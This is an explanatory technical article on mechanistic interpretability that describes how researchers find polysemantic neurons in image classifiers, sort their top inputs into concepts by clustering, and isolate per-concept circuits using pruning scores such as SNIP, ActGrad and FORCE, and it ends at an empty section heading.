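# Isolating single concepts from polysemantic neurons with sparse masks and pruning scores

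## What it means to isolate one concept in a neuron

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal parts of a trained neural network produce a given behaviour, and how. One obstacle is that a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers can address this by deleting connections from the trained network, without changing the others, until the neuron responds to only one of those things. They can then study the remaining subnetwork, which many papers call a "circuit", as a candidate explanation of how the network detects that one thing. Most of the direct evidence comes from image classifiers, networks that name the object in a photograph.

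### Neurons, filters and kernels

A neuron multiplies each output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a simple nonlinear function to produce its activation. The most common such function, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero. Training sets the weights, and a frozen network is one whose weights no longer change.

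Many image networks use convolutional layers, where the counterpart of a neuron is a filter, also called a channel. A filter applies the same weights at every position in the image, so it produces a grid of activations (an activation map) and not a single number. The previous layer supplies a stack of these maps, one per channel, and the filter has a separate small grid of weights for each of them. That small grid, often 3×3 or 5×5, is a kernel. The filter slides each kernel over its own input map, adds the results together position by position, and then adds its bias:

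$$A_{c}^{l} = \sum_{c'=1}^{C_{\text{in}}} w_{c,c'}^{l} * A_{c'}^{l-1} + b_{c}^{l}$$

Here $A_{c}^{l}$ is the map that filter $c$ in layer $l$ produces, $w_{c,c'}^{l}$ is the kernel that links that filter to channel $c'$ in the previous layer, $C_{\text{in}}$ is the number of channels in that previous layer, and $*$ is the sliding operation, called convolution. A kernel is therefore the whole connection between one channel and one filter. In a diagram with filters as dots, each kernel is a line, and deleting the kernel erases that line.

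### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

*Zoom In*, an essay on circuits by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), draws on thousands of hours spent studying individual neurons, mainly in an image classifier called InceptionV1. Many neurons matched one describable thing, such as a curve at a particular angle or the head of a dog, but others did not. The unit labelled 4e:55, for example, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

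Olah and colleagues conclude from feature visualization that neuron 4e:55 responds to both cats and cars without detecting some overlooked visual property that they share. This technique adjusts an artificial image until the neuron responds strongly. The resulting images contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no visible feature in common. A neuron that responds strongly to two or more unrelated concepts is polysemantic. A concept here means a group of inputs that the neuron responds to and that a person would describe in the same way, so the definition depends on human judgement.

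Polysemantic neurons make a network hard to read because their ambiguities multiply. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. Polysemantic neurons also make the results of experiments ambiguous. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that such a neuron mixes the causal pathways of all its concepts. Setting 4e:55 to zero would remove evidence about both cats and cars, so any change in the network's answer could come from either.

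The usual explanation for polysemanticity is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. A feature here is a property of the input that the network encodes as a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) demonstrated superposition in very small networks trained to compress five features into two dimensions and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features, at right angles, when features were active most of the time, but it stored more features, in directions that were no longer all at right angles, when they were rarely active.

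Because the directions overlap, an active feature produces false readings of the others. Suppose the five directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbours are then 72 degrees apart, so reading one feature while only its neighbour is active gives cos 72°, about 0.31, instead of 0. If a more distant feature is active, the false reading is about −0.81. A ReLU removes the negative error, and a small negative bias removes the 0.31 as well, though it also weakens the true signals. The scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together. With five directions spread over two neurons, each neuron must take part in several features.

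Olah and colleagues found a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects cars, using windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads the car signal over several neurons that mostly detect dogs, rather than having another neuron that detects only cars.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of features at right angles, each on its own neuron, that are then rotated. With two features and a 45-degree rotation, both neurons respond to both features, even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Polysemantic units also appear in models with spare capacity. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a real trained network. A researcher can still try to split a neuron without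 knowing why its concepts ended up together.

### The pruning problem

The clearest statement of the task comes from three researchers in Harvard's psychology department, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*. Start with a frozen network whose parameters are $\theta = (\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m)$, a target activation $f$ somewhere inside it, and a set of inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$. Then choose a reduced set of parameters $\bar\theta$ that solves

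$$\min_{\bar\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| f(\theta; x_i) - f(\bar\theta; x_i) \right| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\bar\theta\|_0 \le k, \quad \bar\theta_j \in \{\theta_j, 0\} \text{ for every } j.$$

The sum measures how much the target activation changes across all inputs when the reduced network replaces the full one. The L0 count $\|\bar\theta\|_0$ is the number of nonzero entries in $\bar\theta$, so the first constraint allows at most $k$ nonzero parameters. The second constraint requires each parameter either to keep its trained value or to become zero.

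A mask expresses the same choice as a list of zeros and ones, with one entry per parameter. Multiplying the parameters (0.8, −0.3, 1.1) by the mask (1, 0, 1) gives (0.8, 0, 1.1), which has an L0 count of 2. Hamblin and colleagues mostly treat a whole kernel as one item, so each mask entry switches all the weights in a kernel on or off, and $k$ counts kernels. Since a filter produces a map of activations, they also have to choose which number in the map to use as $f$. To explain the response to particular images, they use the highest activation in each map.

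The rule that parameters can only be kept or removed is unusual. Ordinary pruning alternates between removing weights and fine-tuning, which trains the remaining weights further to make up for the loss. That is sensible when the goal is a small network that works, but Hamblin and colleagues want to find circuits that already exist in the original network. Fine-tuning would defeat that purpose because the adjusted weights could compute the activation in a new way, and a diagram of them would describe the retrained network.

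Even if fine-tuning is banned, there is still a worry that choosing what to delete is itself a way of fitting the data. The worry would be justified if searching the subnetworks of a randomly initialised network can find useful functions, an idea that inspired *Subnetworks and Superposition*, a course project at Brown University by Anand, Foster and Pandiarajan.

Trying every mask and keeping the best is practical only for tiny problems, because the number of ways to keep exactly $k$ of $m$ items is the binomial coefficient $\binom{m}{k}$, which quickly becomes too large. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky trained a network to tell "east" trains from "west" trains by seven features, such as whether a train has a long car. Two of the $\binom{7}{2} = 21$ possible pairs of features are each sufficient for the task, so a random choice succeeds 9.5% of the time, and checking all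 21 is easy. Hamblin and colleagues studied a much larger case, a filter in the image classifier AlexNet with 12,864 kernels upstream of it, which they reduced to 13. There are about $4 \times 10^{43}$ ways to pick 13 kernels from 12,864, and a computer that tested a billion masks per second would need more than $10^{27}$ years to try them all.

### Three aims that look alike

Most pruning is meant to make networks smaller and faster. Engineers usually remove entire filters, because standard numerical software runs a layer with fewer filters more efficiently. They judge the pruned network by how well it still performs its task, and they can fine-tune it. This kind of pruning doesn't require any particular neuron to behave as it did before.

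When the aim is instead to preserve a neuron's whole response, the choice of inputs matters. Hamblin and colleagues computed their scores on 2,000 random photographs, two from each ImageNet class, and measured the correlation between a filter's original activations and those of its pruned version. For the AlexNet filter above, the 13-kernel circuit's activations correlated highly with the originals. The circuit diagram suggested that the filter mainly checks for a magenta dot to the right of centre, which is much simpler than one would guess from a visualization of the filter. If a filter is polysemantic, a successful circuit of this kind is polysemantic too, because it reproduces the filter's response to all inputs.

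To isolate one concept, researchers can keep the same formula and restrict the inputs to images of that concept, such as only the terriers for a filter that responds to both terriers and metal cylinders. This is a preservation objective, since it rewards a subnetwork for keeping the original activations on those images. The formula doesn't penalise a response to metal cylinders, and the full network would achieve a perfect score. Researchers hope that a small enough $k$ will remove the connections used only for cylinders. Whether it does depends partly on whether the two concepts reach the filter through separate connections or share a hidden feature, so an experimenter must also run the pruned network on the cylinders.

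Anand and colleagues instead use a contrastive objective, which directly rewards the neuron for responding to one concept's images and not to others. This objective drops the requirement that the activations match the original ones, so a subnetwork could separate dogs from stripes well but do it differently from the full network.

### Scores and learned masks

Exhaustive search is infeasible, so every practical method approximates it. Some methods give each connection a pruning score, which estimates how much the target would change without that connection, and keep the $k$ connections with the highest scores. Others learn the mask by giving each connection an adjustable value, which an optimiser pushes towards 0 or 1 under an L0 penalty proportional to the number of connections kept. The researcher sets $k$ in advance when using scores, whereas the number of connections in a learned mask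 depends on how the penalty is weighted against the rest of the objective, and the researcher has to choose that weight.

This division goes back to the earliest work on the subject. Some of Mozer and Smolensky's colleagues added penalty terms to the training error so that unneeded weights would decay. Mozer and Smolensky preferred to remove units outright, partly because they wanted an explicit measure of each unit's relevance and partly because they thought balancing two error terms was tricky. Their method gave every unit a coefficient, with 1 for a normal unit and 0 for one that has no influence on the rest of the network. These coefficients are an early form of the mask, although Mozer and Smolensky never changed them and used them only to estimate how much removing a unit would increase the error. On the train problem, the method found one of the two correct pairs in all 100 runs.

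Mozer and Smolensky already listed understanding networks among their purposes. They remarked that one might prefer a simple network that is right in 95% of cases to a complex one that is always right, if the simple one amounts to a readable rule. They also showed that large weights are a poor guide to importance. In one example, a network needed only the first of four inputs, yet it learned an average weight of 1.23 on the second, against 3.15 on the first. Their relevance estimate for the second input was close to zero. They retrained the network after each cut.

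Much of the later pruning research pursued efficiency, but two developments brought pruning back to interpretability. One was SNIP, a 2018 method that applied essentially the same relevance measure to individual connections and pruned in a single step without fine-tuning. The other was the circuits work of Olah and colleagues, who traced by hand how, for example, a car detector draws on detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies. A hand-drawn circuit leaves out many smaller connections, and Hamblin and colleagues wanted to know what justified the omissions and how much of the original response survived them. They took pruning scores based on a network's overall error and based them on one neuron's activation instead. Anand and colleagues then replaced the scores with a learned mask. More recent methods rebuild the neuron itself. *PURE* (2024) splits a polysemantic neuron according to the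 circuits that feed it, and *DUNE* (2026) replaces it with one new subunit per concept.

### Fraction kept, and the trouble with "sparsity"

Papers in this area report the size of a subnetwork as its "sparsity", but some mean the share of the network that remains and others mean the share removed. Hamblin and colleagues call a circuit ".1 sparse" if it retains 10% of the kernels, yet they also speak of "higher" sparsity when fewer kernels remain. The "3%-7% sparsity" of Anand and colleagues is also the share that remains. In *Routing the Lottery* (2026), which builds separate subnetworks for different kinds of data, sparsity is the share removed, so 20–35% counts as moderate pruning. "5% sparsity" could therefore mean that 5% of the network remains or that 95% does. Elhage and colleagues use "sparse" in an unrelated sense, for features that are rarely active.

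The fraction kept, the share of eligible connections that remain, avoids the ambiguity. For the 13-kernel circuit it is 13/12,864, or about 0.1%. Hamblin and colleagues count a kernel as eligible only if it can influence the target filter, which excludes kernels in later layers. Counting every kernel in AlexNet would make the fraction smaller. A fraction of kernels is also not interchangeable with a fraction of individual weights, because a mask over weights can remove some of a kernel's weights and keep the rest.

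## Finding a polysemantic neuron and sorting its inputs by concept

To isolate one concept in a neuron, researchers need a separate set of inputs for each concept that activates it. For a filter that responds to terrier faces and metal cylinders, they collect the pictures that activate it most and sort them into terriers and cylinders. If some cylinder pictures end up among the terriers, the "terrier" subnetwork will also keep connections for cylinders.

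### From top activations to clusters

Looking through the top images of every filter by hand would take a long time, since the last three convolutional layers of AlexNet alone have 896 filters. Hamblin and colleagues automated the search, using a version of AlexNet that they had trained further with a penalty that pushes kernels towards zero. For each filter, they found the 300 highest activations across the ImageNet training set, counting at most one per image.

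They then cropped each image to the receptive field of its activation, the window of pixels that can affect that activation. In a photograph of a terrier beside a fence, the highest activation may come from a window that contains little more than the dog's face. The crop keeps the part that activated the filter and removes much of the rest.

Next, Hamblin and colleagues recorded how every filter in the same layer responded to each crop. The fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 filters, so each crop becomes a list of 256 numbers, or a point in a 256-dimensional space. The target filter can't separate the crops by itself because its activation is high for all of them, but the other 255 filters may respond quite differently to terriers and cylinders. If the 300 points form distinct groups, the target filter is a candidate for polysemanticity.

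Hamblin and colleagues grouped the crops with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds regions where points are tightly packed and leaves isolated points unclustered. It determines the number of clusters from the data, and the user chooses only the minimum cluster size. They set this to 10, so the 300 crops could form anything from 0 to 30 clusters, but the crops rarely formed more than two.

Many other researchers use k-means, which requires choosing the number of clusters, $k$, in advance. It starts with $k$ centres, assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. Every point ends up in a cluster, even if it resembles nothing else there, and the inputs of a neuron with only one concept are still split into $k$ clusters.

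Hamblin and colleagues' search turned up conv5:9, the filter for terriers and metal cylinders. They also studied conv5:161, which responds to monkey faces and written text. The algorithm only grouped the crops, and the researchers named the concepts by looking at them. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) also automates the naming, using CLIP to propose two concepts for each cluster of image patches. CLIP is a model that places images and text in a shared space, with each picture close to words that describe it.

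The same approach works for text. In *NeuronScope* (2026), HDBSCAN found three clusters among the text segments associated with one neuron in a Llama language model.

### Clustering activations or contributions

A layer's activations are not the only thing a researcher can cluster. *PURE* instead uses contributions, which measure how much each unit in the previous layer adds to the target neuron's activation on a given image. The assumption is that different concepts reach the neuron through different connections. For unit $i$ in the previous layer and target neuron $k$, the contribution is

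$$R_i = A_i \, \frac{\partial A_k}{\partial A_i},$$

where $A_i$ and $A_k$ are the activations of the two units and the derivative is the rate at which $A_k$ changes as $A_i$ changes. When unit $i$ feeds directly into an active ReLU neuron, this derivative is simply the weight between them, so the contribution is activation times weight.

One neuron that *PURE* splits responds to both hairy dogs and mazes. Suppose such a neuron has three inputs with weights 2, 1 and 2. A dog picture activates the inputs at 3, 1 and 0, which gives contributions of (6, 1, 0). A maze picture activates them at 0, 1 and 3, which gives (0, 1, 6). The contributions add to 7 in both cases, so the neuron's activation is the same for the dog and the maze, but the two lists are easy to tell apart.

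*PURE* compares this approach with an earlier one that clusters activations. In *Disentangling Neuron Representations with Concept Vectors*, O'Mahony, Andrearczyk and colleagues (2023) took a neuron's top 100 images, averaged each channel's activations over each whole image, clustered the resulting lists, and used each cluster's average as the direction of one concept.

For the comparison, *PURE* takes the 100 images that most activate each neuron in the penultimate layer of three ImageNet classifiers, ResNet-34, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101. It runs k-means on the contributions and, separately, on the activations of the neuron's own layer. It then crops the images to the parts that matter to the neuron and uses CLIP to measure how similar the crops are. In a good clustering, crops are close to others in their own cluster and far from those in other clusters.

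Contributions separated the crops better than activations did in all three networks, with two, three, four or five clusters. For two clusters in ResNet-101, the result was close to that of a method that needs much more computation, which clustered the crops themselves using the large vision model DINOv2.

This is probably because a layer's activations reflect everything in the image, including objects irrelevant to the target neuron. *PURE* gives the example of a neuron that responds to vegetation on the horizon. Some of its top images also contain airplanes or boats, which activate other neurons in the layer. Two images can therefore have very different lists of activations even though the target neuron responded to the same thing in both. Their lists of contributions stay similar because a unit that detects airplanes contributes little to this neuron.

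This comparison doesn't directly test Hamblin and colleagues' procedure, because *PURE* computed both activations and contributions on full images. Cropping first would remove some of the airplanes and boats, but it would help less in the last layers of a ResNet, where the receptive field can cover the entire image.

*DUNE*, which also clusters contributions, reports more mixed results from the last layer of a DINOv2 model. The table compares three ways of forming the groups and a control that splits each neuron's weights at random. Coherence is the similarity of the images that most activate each resulting unit, measured in the network's activation space. Predictability is the correlation between a unit's activations on new images and those predicted from a single named concept. Both are percentages, and higher is better.

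| What the method clusters | Algorithm | Coherence | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions | HDBSCAN | 64.9 | 34.1 |
| Contributions | k-means | 52.7 | 35.6 |
| Activations | HDBSCAN | 80.1 | 25.7 |
| Nothing (random split) | none | 35.7 | 13.4 |

Clustering activations gives the best coherence, but this measure favours activations because it is computed in the same space used to form the clusters. Clustering contributions gives better predictability, and a panel of three vision-language models also preferred the resulting units. The activation version also builds its units differently, so clustering may not explain the whole gap. HDBSCAN is clearly better than k-means on coherence and slightly worse on predictability.

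### Two tests of polysemanticity

Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks*, replace clustering with class labels and a fixed threshold. They first look for channels that matter to at least two ImageNet classes. A channel matters to a class if it supplies more than 3% of the layer's total contribution to that class's score in at least 75% of the class's training images. This standard is demanding because the layer they studied, the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50, has 2,048 channels, so an equal share would be about 0.05%.

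A channel can matter to two classes because it detects something they share, as with two breeds of dog. To rule this out, Hesse and colleagues average the contributions from the previous layer over all training images of each class. This gives one vector per class, $u$ and $v$, which they compare by cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\| \, \|v\|}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For the dog and maze vectors above, it is 1/37, or about 0.03. Hesse and colleagues call a channel polysemantic for a pair of classes if the similarity is below 0.5.

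Hesse and colleagues' main example is channel 1660, which matters to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower". The similarity between the two concepts' vectors is 0.47 (an angle of about 62 degrees), so the channel only just passes, and the two concepts activate it partly through the same inputs. Hesse and colleagues still managed to separate the concepts by dividing the channel's incoming weights between two new channels.

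They chose all three thresholds by hand. To check the 0.5 threshold, they used WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings in a hierarchy, where two dog breeds are close together and a clock and a cauliflower are far apart. Almost all the class pairs below the threshold were far apart in WordNet. This is good evidence that the test seldom labels related classes as unrelated, but it doesn't show how many polysemantic channels the test misses.

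Gupta and Kumar (2025), in *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, score each neuron with a polysemanticity index. They convert the neuron's top 50 image patches to CLIP vectors, run k-means with two, three, four and five clusters, and keep the number of clusters that separates the patches best. The index combines three measures of the resulting clustering.

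The first is geometric separation, $S$. If $a$ is a patch's average distance to the other patches in its cluster and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other cluster, the patch scores $(b - a)/\max(a, b)$, and $S$ is the average score over all patches. For example, a patch with $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$ scores 0.75. The second, $Q$, measures how well the clusters agree with class labels, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (a perfect match). For the third, $D$, Gupta and Kumar compare each cluster's average vector with 1,602 text prompts and subtract the second-best match from the best. A large gap means one description fits the cluster much better than any other.

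All three measures can be above zero by chance, since k-means will divide any cloud of points. Gupta and Kumar therefore recompute each one on 20 randomised versions of the data, known as the null. They subtract the null's mean $\mu$ from the real score $X$, divide by the null's standard deviation $\sigma$, convert the result to a number between 0 and 1, and multiply the three numbers:

$$\hat{X} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(X - \mu)/\sigma}}, \qquad \text{PSI} = \hat{S} \cdot \hat{Q} \cdot \hat{D}$$

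Each measure is 0.5 at chance level, so a neuron with no structure should have an index of about 0.125. Because the measures are multiplied, one weak measure lowers the whole index.

For $Q$, the null shuffles the cluster assignments, which is a sensible control. For $D$, it shuffles the text or takes text from an unrelated subject. The null for $S$ has a serious problem, at least as the paper describes it. It rotates all the patch vectors together, which leaves every distance unchanged, so the rotated patches should be exactly as well separated as the real ones, and $\hat{S}$ should be about 0.5 for every neuron. Yet Gupta and Kumar report that $\hat{S}$ distinguishes real neurons from the null perfectly in layer4, the last block of their ResNet-50, with an AUROC of 1.000. (AUROC is the probability that a random real neuron scores higher than a random null one, so 0.5 is chance.) For the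 full index in the same layer, the paper's table gives an AUROC of 0.987, but its text gives 0.599.

The main finding is that the index rises with depth. The median neuron in layer4 scored higher than three quarters of the neurons in layer3. The top neurons in layer3 respond to textures and patterns such as fur or latticework, while those in layer4 respond to things like dog faces and car wheels. Gupta and Kumar conclude that deeper layers are more polysemantic. The index may explain part of the difference, because $Q$ is higher when clusters match object classes. Fur and latticework each appear in many classes, so a layer3 neuron that responded to both could be highly polysemantic and still score low.

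The rankings are also unstable. With 40 patches per neuron instead of 50, the ranking correlated with the original at only 0.42, and with 10 patches the correlation fell to 0.21. Changing CLIP's text encoder produced $D$ scores that correlated with the originals at 0.21. The index may help researchers choose which neurons to look at first, but its value for any single neuron means little.

Gupta and Kumar also tested ten high-scoring neurons by pasting new patches over the most activating part of an image. A patch from the same cluster raised the activation, but a patch from the neuron's other cluster lowered it. The drop is surprising because patches from both clusters are among the neuron's strongest activators. Perhaps the activation also depends on the rest of the image.

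### How the sorting goes wrong

All of these clustering methods start from a neuron's highest activations, so they can miss a concept that activates it only moderately. The 300 crops that Hamblin and colleagues used for each filter come from about 0.02% of the ImageNet training images. The methods can also drop rare concepts. O'Mahony and colleagues studied a neuron whose top 100 images showed apples, sports and, in three cases, a net-like pattern. Their method discards clusters with fewer than five images, so it dropped the net-like pattern.

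If the sorting misses a concept, nobody will check whether the isolated subnetwork still responds to it. For example, a subnetwork that keeps apples and loses sports may still respond to nets. Sampling more widely reduces this risk. *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025), which studies language models, draws examples from several high percentiles of a neuron's activations, and *DUNE* uses up to 400,000 activations per neuron.

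Fixing the number of clusters can also force different concepts into the same cluster. *PURE* used two clusters in most of its experiments, but at least two of its neurons seemed to have three meanings, so one cluster had to hold two of them. When this happens, the images within a cluster remain almost as varied as they were before clustering. One of these neurons came from a random sample of only five, which suggests that such cases are not rare.

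HDBSCAN doesn't require a fixed number of clusters, but its minimum cluster size still affects the number, with a smaller minimum giving more clusters. *DUNE* normally uses a minimum of 1,000. To match the number of units in a competing method, it adjusted either this minimum or the number of activations. In one configuration, HDBSCAN split 673 of the layer's 768 neurons, but this count of polysemantic neurons applies only to those settings.

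Class labels are a poor substitute for concepts. Written text, one of the two concepts in conv5:161, appears in photographs of menus, book jackets and websites but isn't an ImageNet class, so a test that compares whole classes could easily miss it. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition depends on class labels and expect it to work better in later layers.

Classes can also distort clustering that doesn't use labels. In *PURE*, many of the top images for one neuron showed lacewings, a kind of insect. These images were so similar that k-means put them in one cluster and everything else in the other, whether it clustered activations or contributions. Comparing the clusters with the class labels would reveal the problem.

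Splitting one concept in two is the hardest error to notice. O'Mahony and colleagues found a neuron that responds to underwater scenes. Its images formed two clusters at one distance threshold, one of general scenes such as coral and one of scuba divers, but a single cluster at a higher threshold. Neither grouping is clearly wrong. In *PURE*, another neuron seems to respond to the triangular shapes in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separates the windmills from the dogs. This weakens the main comparison in *PURE*, which relies on CLIP to determine which images belong together.

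Asking people to inspect the clusters doesn't solve this. O'Mahony and colleagues showed eight participants sets of images that each contained one intruder from another concept, and they picked it out every time. They would probably do just as well with windmills and dogs, since each group looks coherent by itself. Extracting a subnetwork for each group is more informative. If both groups depend on the same triangle detector, the two subnetworks should be nearly identical, and each should respond to the other group's images. Hamblin and colleagues made this comparison for the terriers and cylinders, and repeated it with the same images split at random.

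## Ranking connections with pruning scores

Once the inputs are in groups, a researcher can find which connections the neuron needs for each group. The most direct way is to delete one connection, rerun the inputs, record how much the neuron's activation changes, and repeat for every other connection. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) calls the resulting ranking an oracle. This method is slow. Ranking the 12,864 kernels upstream of the AlexNet filter on a set of 2,000 photographs takes about 26 million runs of the network.

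A pruning score replaces these runs with a quick estimate for each connection, so choosing a circuit only requires sorting the connections by score. However, sorting treats the effect of deleting many connections as the sum of their separate effects, which is often wrong in a deep network.

### Magnitude

The simplest score is the average size of a kernel's weights:

$$S_{\text{mag}} = \frac{1}{K_h K_w} \sum_{h,w} |w_{h,w}|$$

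Here $K_h$ and $K_w$ are the kernel's height and width, and $w_{h,w}$ are its weights.

Magnitude scores rank kernels by the size of their weights, on the reasoning that a kernel with small weights adds little to its filter. But a kernel with large weights also adds little if its input channel is nearly inactive, and a kernel several layers upstream may have large weights only because other neurons depend on it. Magnitude also doesn't depend on the images, so the ranking is the same for terriers as for metal cylinders.

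### SNIP

*SNIP* (Lee, Ajanthan and Torr, 2018) gives a fast way to approximate the effect of removing a connection. Each connection $j$ has a mask entry $z_j$ that multiplies its weight $\theta_j$. The exact effect of removal is the difference between the target's activation at $z_j = 1$ and at $z_j = 0$. Lee and colleagues instead let $z_j$ take values in between and measure the slope of the activation with respect to $z_j$ at $z_j = 1$. This slope would equal the exact effect if the activation changed at a constant rate as $z_j$ fell from 1 to 0.

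The network only ever uses the product $z_j\theta_j$, so the chain rule turns the slope into weight times gradient:

$$\left.\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j}\right|_{z=1} = \theta_j \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta_j}$$

The gradient $\partial f / \partial \theta_j$ describes the effect of a tiny change to the weight. Pruning removes the whole weight, so the score multiplies the gradient by the weight. One forward pass and one backward pass give the gradients for every connection.

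SNIP then takes the absolute value, so a connection that suppresses the target can rank as high as one that excites it. Lee and colleagues applied the score to a network's error before training. Hamblin and colleagues apply it to the target's activation and average it over the weights in each kernel:

$$S_{\text{snip}} = \frac{1}{K_h K_w} \sum_{h,w} \left| w_{h,w} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_{h,w}} \right|$$

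For a set of images, they add up the scores from each image. The choice of images therefore affects the ranking.

For example, suppose a neuron has four connections with weights (1.5, 1.0, 0.5, 4.0) and a bias of zero. A picture of a dog gives it the inputs (2, 0, 1, 0.1), and a picture of stripes gives it (0, 3, 1, 0.1). The neuron's activation is 3.9 in both cases. The gradient with respect to each weight is the input, so the SNIP score is weight times input.

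| Connection | Magnitude | SNIP score on the dog | SNIP score on the stripes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

If only one connection is kept, ranking by magnitude selects the fourth, and the neuron's activation falls to 0.4 for both pictures. Ranking by SNIP scores computed on the dog picture selects the first, which gives an activation of 3.0 for the dog and 0 for the stripes. If two connections are kept, SNIP adds the third, and the activations rise to 3.5 for the dog and 0.5 for the stripes. The third connection carries something that the two pictures share, so keeping it preserves more of the dog response but also restores some of the stripe response.

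Ranking by magnitude and keeping the top two connections would also separate the pictures (3.4 against 0.4), but only because the dog connection happens to have a larger weight than the stripe connection. Adding the SNIP scores from both pictures gives the four connections scores of 3.0, 3.0, 1.0 and 0.8. Keeping the top two, which are the first and second, leaves a neuron that still responds equally to dogs and stripes.

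The SNIP scores in this example are exact because the neuron stays active and adds up its inputs. If it had a bias of −2, its activation for the dog would be 1.9. Removing the first connection would then lower the total to −1.1, which the ReLU would replace with zero. The activation would fall by 1.9, but the SNIP score would still be 3.0.

### ActGrad

Molchanov and colleagues reached a very similar score from another direction, by asking what happens when some activation $a$ inside the network becomes zero. A first-order Taylor expansion, which extends the current slope in a straight line, gives

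$$f(a = 0) = f(a) - a \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a} + R,$$

where $R$ is the error of the straight line. Dropping $R$ leaves $|a \, \partial f / \partial a|$ as the estimated change, or activation times gradient. Molchanov and colleagues used it to remove whole channels. Hamblin and colleagues, who call it ActGrad, apply it to the map that a single kernel produces before the filter adds its kernels together:

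$$S_{\text{actgrad}} = \frac{1}{H W} \sum_{h,w} \left| a_{h,w} \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial a_{h,w}} \right|$$

$H$ and $W$ are the height and width of that map. For a single weight in an ordinary layer, $a$ is the weight times its input, so ActGrad equals SNIP.

The two scores can differ for a kernel because they take absolute values at different stages. Consider a kernel that detects edges by subtracting one pixel from its neighbour. On a flat grey patch the two terms cancel, so the kernel outputs zero and removing it would change nothing. ActGrad correctly gives it a score of zero, but SNIP can give it a high score because it takes the absolute value for each weight separately. If a kernel instead raises the target from one position in the image and lowers it from another, these effects can cancel in SNIP, which adds up the positions before taking the absolute value, whereas ActGrad counts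 both.

Molchanov and colleagues left out $R$ mainly because it takes a lot of computation, and partly because ReLUs tend to make it smaller. In a network built only from ReLUs, convolutions and max-pooling, the target is a piecewise linear function of any one activation, so the straight-line approximation is exact until some neuron switches on or off, as happens in the example of the neuron with a bias of −2.

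### FORCE

SNIP and ActGrad estimate the effect of removing each kernel while the rest of the network is intact, so their scores can be wrong for a circuit that keeps only 0.1% of its kernels. Suppose a target adds two inputs of 0.9 and caps the total at 1. The total before the cap is 1.8, so a small change in either input has no effect and both connections score zero. Removing one lowers the target only from 1 to 0.9, but removing both lowers it to 0. The reverse error also occurs, since two connections that cancel each other can both score highly even though removing both has no effect.

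de Jorge, Sanyal and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Skeletonization*, therefore compute the gradient in the pruned network. They call the result foresight connection sensitivity, or FORCE:

$$S_{\text{force}} = \left| \theta_j \, \frac{\partial f(\bar\theta)}{\partial \bar\theta_j} \right|$$

As before, $\bar\theta$ is the reduced set of parameters, and the target's activation $f$ replaces the network's error. The definition is circular because computing the score requires the pruned network, which the score is supposed to determine. De Jorge and colleagues get around this by pruning in rounds. They compute the scores, remove some connections, recompute the scores in the smaller network, and repeat.

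The gradients change less between rounds if each round removes only a modest share of what is left. With $m$ connections at the start, $k$ at the end and $T$ rounds, the number kept after round $t$ is

$$k_t = \exp\left(\frac{t}{T} \log k + \left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right) \log m\right) = m \left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^{t/T}.$$

Pruning 10,000 kernels to 100 in ten rounds means keeping about 63% of the remaining kernels each round, which leaves 6,310, 3,981, 2,512, 1,585, 1,000, 631, 398, 251, 158 and finally 100. The number removed falls from 3,690 in the first round to 58 in the last. Hamblin and colleagues also use ten rounds and this schedule. Their appendix describes $k_t$ as the number of kernels masked, but the formula gives the number kept.

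A simpler version, Iterative SNIP, removes connections permanently. FORCE sets them to zero but keeps computing each one's score from its original weight and the gradient it would receive, so it can restore connections in a later round. In the capped example, both connections score zero, so either method might prune both in the same round. The total would then be 0 and each connection would score 0.9, so FORCE could restore one, while Iterative SNIP could restore neither.

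De Jorge and colleagues found that pruning in rounds works much better than pruning all at once when most of the weights are removed. One-shot SNIP often did worse than random pruning once it had removed more than about 95% of the weights, while networks pruned in rounds could still learn after losing up to 99.5%. However, they pruned before training and measured accuracy after it, whereas a frozen network's remaining weights can't be trained to compensate for the pruned ones.

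Hamblin and colleagues also point out that each round estimates changes relative to the network left by the previous round, not the original network. Small errors could therefore add up, and the activation could drift away from the one the circuit is supposed to preserve.

### Measuring the change

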